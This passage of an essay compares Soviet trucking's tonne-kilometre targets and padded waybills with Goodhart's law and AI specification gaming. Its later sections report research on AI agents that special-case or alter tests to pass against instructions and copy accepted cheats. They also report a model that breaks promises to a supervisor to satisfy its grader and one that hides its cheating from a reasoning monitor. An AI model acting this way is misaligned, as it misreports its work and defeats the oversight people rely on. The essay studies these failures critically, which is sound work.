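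The same source gives an alternative figure of 8.0% for 1945. From 1950 to 1960 the excess stayed between about 1% and 2%, so detours can have added very little to the railways' freight work in those years.

Besides detours, false reports also inflated the tonne-kilometre figures. Train crews received bonuses for saving fuel and could earn more by overstating the weight of the train. When two locomotives pulled one train, each driver sometimes reported the whole load. Some of the real detours were sensible. Williams warns that too much emphasis on short routes could clog the direct lines and slow trains down.

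Tariff tonne-kilometres also left room to exaggerate the weight. The railways weighed a sample of about 300,000 cars a year and found that waybills overstated the weight by an average of half a tonne to three tonnes per car.

The tariff count still gave credit for needlessly long hauls. Coal from a mine 2,000 km away counted for twice as many tariff tonne-kilometres as coal from a mine 1,000 km away, if each train took the shortest route. The average haul grew by a third between 1928 and 1960.

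The state used other means to discourage long hauls. Under the freight rates of 1948, the charge for coal fell to 3.6 kopecks per tonne-kilometre at 1,500 km, then rose to 4.02 kopecks at 3,000 km. Sugar beet shipments incurred a 50% surcharge beyond 300 km. Planners also drew up zones that limited how far coal could travel from each coalfield. Yet in 1954 Lazar Kaganovich, a former transport minister, complained that customers took no interest in freight rates or in where their goods came from. "They will do anything to get the commodity," he said. The share of coal that travelled more than 2,600 km had risen from 5.9% to 7.1% in a year.

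The tonne-kilometre target was only one reason for these distances. Soviet coal and ore lay far apart, and the country had no waterway like the American Great Lakes to take bulk freight off the railways. High charges for short hauls also pushed short-distance freight onto trucks, which raised the average distance of the freight that stayed on the rails. In 1959 the average Soviet rail haul was about 810 km, compared with about 645 km in the United States by Williams's nearest equivalent measure.

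Tariff tonne-kilometres would not have removed the preference for long hauls in trucking either. In the table of jobs above, the distant brickworks would still score 500, because 100 km is the shortest route from there to the site.

### Could democratic planning have done better?

Nove proposed letting customers and suppliers deal with each other directly, which he recognised as a market solution. He wanted a socialist economy that combined markets with some central planning. The Belgian Marxist economist Ernest Mandel thought Nove had conceded too much to markets. *In Defence of Socialist Planning* (Mandel, 1986) objects that the Soviet Union was a poor test of planning because of its backwardness, war damage and misrule by bureaucrats.

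Mandel also finds the figure of 12 million products misleading because it includes spare parts, intermediate goods and many versions of the same article. Factories already order most intermediate goods to specification, and most production follows patterns known in advance. He argues that workers and consumers could therefore plan production democratically, using computers for the calculations. Large firms already plan this way internally. When one General Motors factory makes truck bodies for another, the number depends on how many trucks the company plans to build, and the factories do not trade through a market.

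Some haulage fits Mandel's description well. A dairy needs its milk collected every day, and road builders can say weeks ahead how much gravel they will use. Customers with a say in the plan would also have had reason to object when a depot hauled gravel that nobody had ordered. But a dispatcher also has to know which road flooded overnight and which site ran out of bricks this morning. A computer can work out the best routes only after somebody has reported this, and a site manager who wants a truck quickly has a reason to exaggerate.

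Nove had already replied to the democratic part of the argument in his book. An official who allocates steel plate or directs trains in Ukraine cannot see all the consequences of sending a load to one customer instead of another. Nove did not think grassroots democracy would help, and he doubted that an elected assembly could sensibly vote on who should get a consignment of leather. Harman, a British Marxist who also opposed market socialism, quotes Nove's conclusion about the choice between markets and orders from the centre: "There is no third way." Nove conceded that shortages made every problem of Soviet planning worse, and that they came partly from the leadership's determination to grow as fast as possible. But he expected democratic institutions to increase the demands on the economy and so worsen the shortages.

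In *The Myth of Market Socialism*, a later rejoinder, Mandel wrote that he and Nove disagreed about whether a society without markets, classes or a state was feasible and whether it was desirable, not about why the Soviet economy was failing. Mandel thought it was both. By his account, Nove firmly denied that it was feasible and was hesitant about whether it was desirable. Soviet trucking bears only on feasibility, and only indirectly, because neither a depot's drivers nor its customers had a vote on its plan.

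## How the case bears on Goodhart's law and AI

In 1975, while Soviet officials were still adjusting their success indicators, the British economist Charles Goodhart described a similar difficulty in monetary policy. He wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". A central bank might notice that prices rise slowly whenever a certain measure of money grows slowly. If the bank then holds that measure down, lenders and borrowers may switch to kinds of credit that the measure doesn't count, and prices may rise quickly anyway.

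### From monetary policy to Soviet nails

Goodhart's original statement was about prediction and can hold even if nobody cheats. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paraphrase. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with noticing the problem before Goodhart. Campbell was interested in how people exploit a measure once decisions depend on it, which is closer to what happened in Soviet trucking.

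Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, applies Goodhart's law to Soviet production statistics, which officials at every level used to control enterprises and judge their success. He writes that people respond to such control in ways that distort the indicator. This left historians with unreliable figures. Soviet national income in 1987 was 10.8 times its 1950 level by the official count and 5.8 times by the CIA's estimate. The two counts also defined national income differently, so the gap does not measure how much managers distorted their reports.

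Writers on AI took their Soviet examples from factories. *Goodhart's Law*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI alignment, describes a factory that made many tiny shoes because its superiors counted shoes. *What is Goodhart's law?*, an explainer on AISafety.info, has a footnote with the best-known story, in which nail factories made tiny nails when the target was set by number and giant ones when it was set by weight. The explainer calls this story "possibly fictional", and the giant nail does seem to come from a joke in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil* around 1960.

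The evidence is better for other goods than for trucking. Nove's *An Economic History of the USSR* mentions steel sheet that was too heavy because the plan was in tons, and the heavy chandeliers and oversized sofas that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained about in 1959. The same passage has one sentence on trucks that made useless journeys to fulfil plans in tonne-kilometres.

No text on AI appears to analyse the trucking case. At most, someone quotes Nove's sentence in an online discussion. The trucks are a better example than the nails in one respect, because the waste is harder to see. A giant nail is obviously useless, but a heap of unneeded gravel is still good gravel, with correct paperwork.

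### The goal, the measure and the optimiser

Specification gaming means that an AI system satisfies its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes what designers want (the ideal specification), the objective they write down (the design specification) and what the system does (the revealed specification). The table applies these terms to trucking and to an AI model that writes computer programs.

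| | Road haulage | AI model that writes programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal specification | Goods delivered where customers need them | Programs that do what the user asked for |
| Design specification | Tonne-kilometres | Number of tests passed |
| Optimiser | Directors, dispatchers and drivers | The training algorithm, and later the model itself |
| Feedback | Bonuses, reprimands and next year's plan | A reward that the algorithm uses to adjust the model |
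| Revealed specification, when things go wrong | Gravel hauled to a heap; invented trips | Programs that return the expected answers without solving the problem |

The trucking case differs from AI training most in who or what optimises for the metric. A dispatcher knew about the bonus and chose jobs with it in mind. In reinforcement learning, the usual way of training a model with rewards, a grader (a simple program or another model) scores the model's attempts at a task. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring actions more likely. This can produce gaming even if the model has no internal representation of the score.

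In an early example, which OpenAI described in 2016, an AI system steering a boat in a racing video game learned to circle endlessly in a harbour because it earned more points there than by finishing the race. This closely resembles a needless haul, since the boat did earn its points under the rules as written, just as a truck that takes gravel to a useless heap does carry it there.

A false waybill is different because the record no longer matches what happened. The equivalent in programming is a model that rewrites the test file or interferes with the grading program. A model that leaves the tests alone but writes a program that simply returns the expected answers falls in between. The program does pass the tests, just as the truck does carry its gravel, but the model falsely presents it as a solution. If the instructions forbid the trick, it also breaks the rules, as *pripiski* did.

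### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure happens with any imperfect measure. Suppose that a haulage job's score M is its usefulness G plus an error X:

M = G + X

A job's tonne-kilometre score can be treated as its usefulness plus an error, which is whatever weight and distance add to the score without making the job more useful. If usefulness and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a job that scores 100 points above average will typically be only 50 points more useful than average. Planners who chose the highest-scoring jobs would therefore also have selected for error, even if every haulier had been honest.

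Extremal failure occurs when optimisation pushes the measure outside the range in which it worked. Overloading is the clearest case in trucking. Extra weight meant more transport from the same vehicle up to its rated load, but beyond that the tonne-kilometre total kept rising while the truck wore out. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems with AI agents, treats this kind of failure as especially worrying because a system's behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

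Causal failure occurs when an intervention changes how the measure relates to the goal. In the simplest form, someone alters the measure directly, as a driver does by writing down extra kilometres.

Adversarial failure involves a person or system whose goals differ from the overseer's. One form is the "cobra effect", named after a story that the British in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant, who doubt that this happened, say that the reward changes what the agent pursues from its own goal, G₀, to G₀ + M, where M is the overseer's measure. The agent then looks for something the overseer had taken as fixed and changes it to raise M. Soviet planners assumed that freight moved because somebody wanted it, but if the Jõgeva depot's taxi driver remembered correctly, the depot found that it could move freight nobody wanted.

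Needless hauls, false waybills and a preference for heavy, long-distance jobs all count as adversarial when hauliers choose them to meet the plan. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. The Soviet case supports this objection because the three practices need different remedies. Crediting only the shortest approved route removes the reward for a detour, and weighing the truck exposes a false weight, but neither stops a dispatcher from choosing bricks over furniture.

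### Whether cheating spreads

Raevald describes invented trips as an open secret that managers welcomed. If so, drivers may have padded their waybills partly because they saw others get away with it. Depot records are not enough to test this, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested something similar with AI agents (models that carry out tasks using tools). Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of which ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

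Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to alter the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. Their position was a little like that of a Soviet manager with an output plan and no supplies. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or report the fault.

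When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their members' work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence explaining to teams that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when given this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

Cheating then spread quickly. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. A teammate's warning about the faulty test worked much better when the earlier cheat had no label (20% of agents cheated) than when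 it was marked as accepted (82%).

These results fit the idea that tolerance from superiors encourages padding. But agents could also learn a working method from the shared record, which may explain why so many copied a cheat that the reviewer had rejected. Drivers who regarded invented trips as an open secret already knew the method, so a colleague's bonus could only have shown them that it was safe to use.

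The agents' habit of cheating did not last well, whereas a Soviet depot kept its drivers and their habits for years. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, against 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure fell to 39%. Vaid also placed a single cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and the others 2%, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

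Not every model cheated when given a flawed measure and a bad example. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this.

### Knowing the purpose and following the grader

Current language models are closer in understanding to the depot's staff, who knew that nobody needed the gravel heap, than to the boat in the video game, which had no concept of a race. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes 40 scenarios in which agents work towards a key performance indicator, a business version of the success indicator, and can reach it by breaking ethical, legal or safety rules. When asked afterwards to judge what they had done, models often called their own conduct unethical.

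Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied how a model behaves when it has learned that its grader and its developers want different things. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed.

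Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although using it was the way to complete the task. The table shows how often they broke the promise, in about 300 runs per condition.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

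The late version had been breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. It became honest only when the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences, which was the closest these experiments came to *pripiski*.

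Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader's side grew during training, while preferences between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. They separately compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Changing what the grader supposedly wanted shifted the coding style of the version trained to cheat by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

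The late version of o3 behaved much like a depot whose managers know that the ministry wants goods delivered but pays for tonne-kilometres. Rudner and Toner describe a possible remedy, inverse reward design, in which a system treats its stated objective as evidence of what its designers want rather than as a complete statement of it. This could help when a system has not learned what its designers want, but the depot's staff already knew the goal and needed a reason to act on it.

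The model's aim is harder to determine. A depot director pursued tonne-kilometres only to earn the bonus. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that treats approval as an end in itself from one that seeks approval to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification. Only the second would resemble the director, but their test cannot tell the two apart.

### Where trucks and models part

Drivers had interests outside the plan, such as selling petrol or taking private jobs, and they had to fear prosecution and keep witnesses quiet. A model in training has no side business, and the reward directly shapes how it behaves. Designers who find unwanted behaviour can often change the reward and retrain the model.

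AI researchers can experiment in ways that Soviet planners could not. Højmark and colleagues gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs and compared the results. The Soviet ministries could try a reform on a few enterprises, as they did in 1966, but they could not run the same depot twice with the same director, roads and customers.

Retraining may not solve the problem. A model that works out what its grader scores highly will earn as much reward as one that shares its designers' aims, so training cannot distinguish the two by reward alone. A new reward may only teach the model what the grader now scores highly. The 1965 reform had a similar weakness, since it changed the measure but left enterprises with the same interest in meeting whatever measure their superiors chose.

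Penalties can also encourage concealment. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating and included the result in the model's reward. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating but hid its intention. Soviet drivers similarly invented trips to hide their overloads. The penalty could have this effect on the model without causing fear, because training favoured whatever escaped detection.

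The best reason to compare the two cases is that both rely on a summary of the work. Ministries saw totals because, as Nove argued, they could not handle the detail of every job. An automated grader uses test results because its designers cannot write down everything they want from a program. In either summary, useful work can look identical to work that only raises the score.

To make measures harder to game, Manheim suggests that overseers keep some secret, choose them at random, use several at once or settle on them only after the work is done. He warns that secrecy can make people distrust a measure and think it unfair. Secrecy would also have been hard to use in Soviet trucking, because haulage directors had to know their targets to request trucks and fuel. It is much easier with programs, and Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Running these tests takes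 little compute, and each one directly checks whether the program gives a right answer.

The Soviet railways' sample weighings were a similar check, but a scale could not show whether anyone needed the coal. To learn that, an inspector would have had to ask the customer, who might have been reluctant to offend a supplier. AI designers face the same limit when a task has no answer that a program can check, as with much advice and research. They may then have to rely on human approval, which rewards what looks right to the supervisor. *What is Goodhart's law?* gives the example of a supervisor who tries to train a model to be honest but instead trains it to repeat the supervisor's beliefs, including the mistaken ones.
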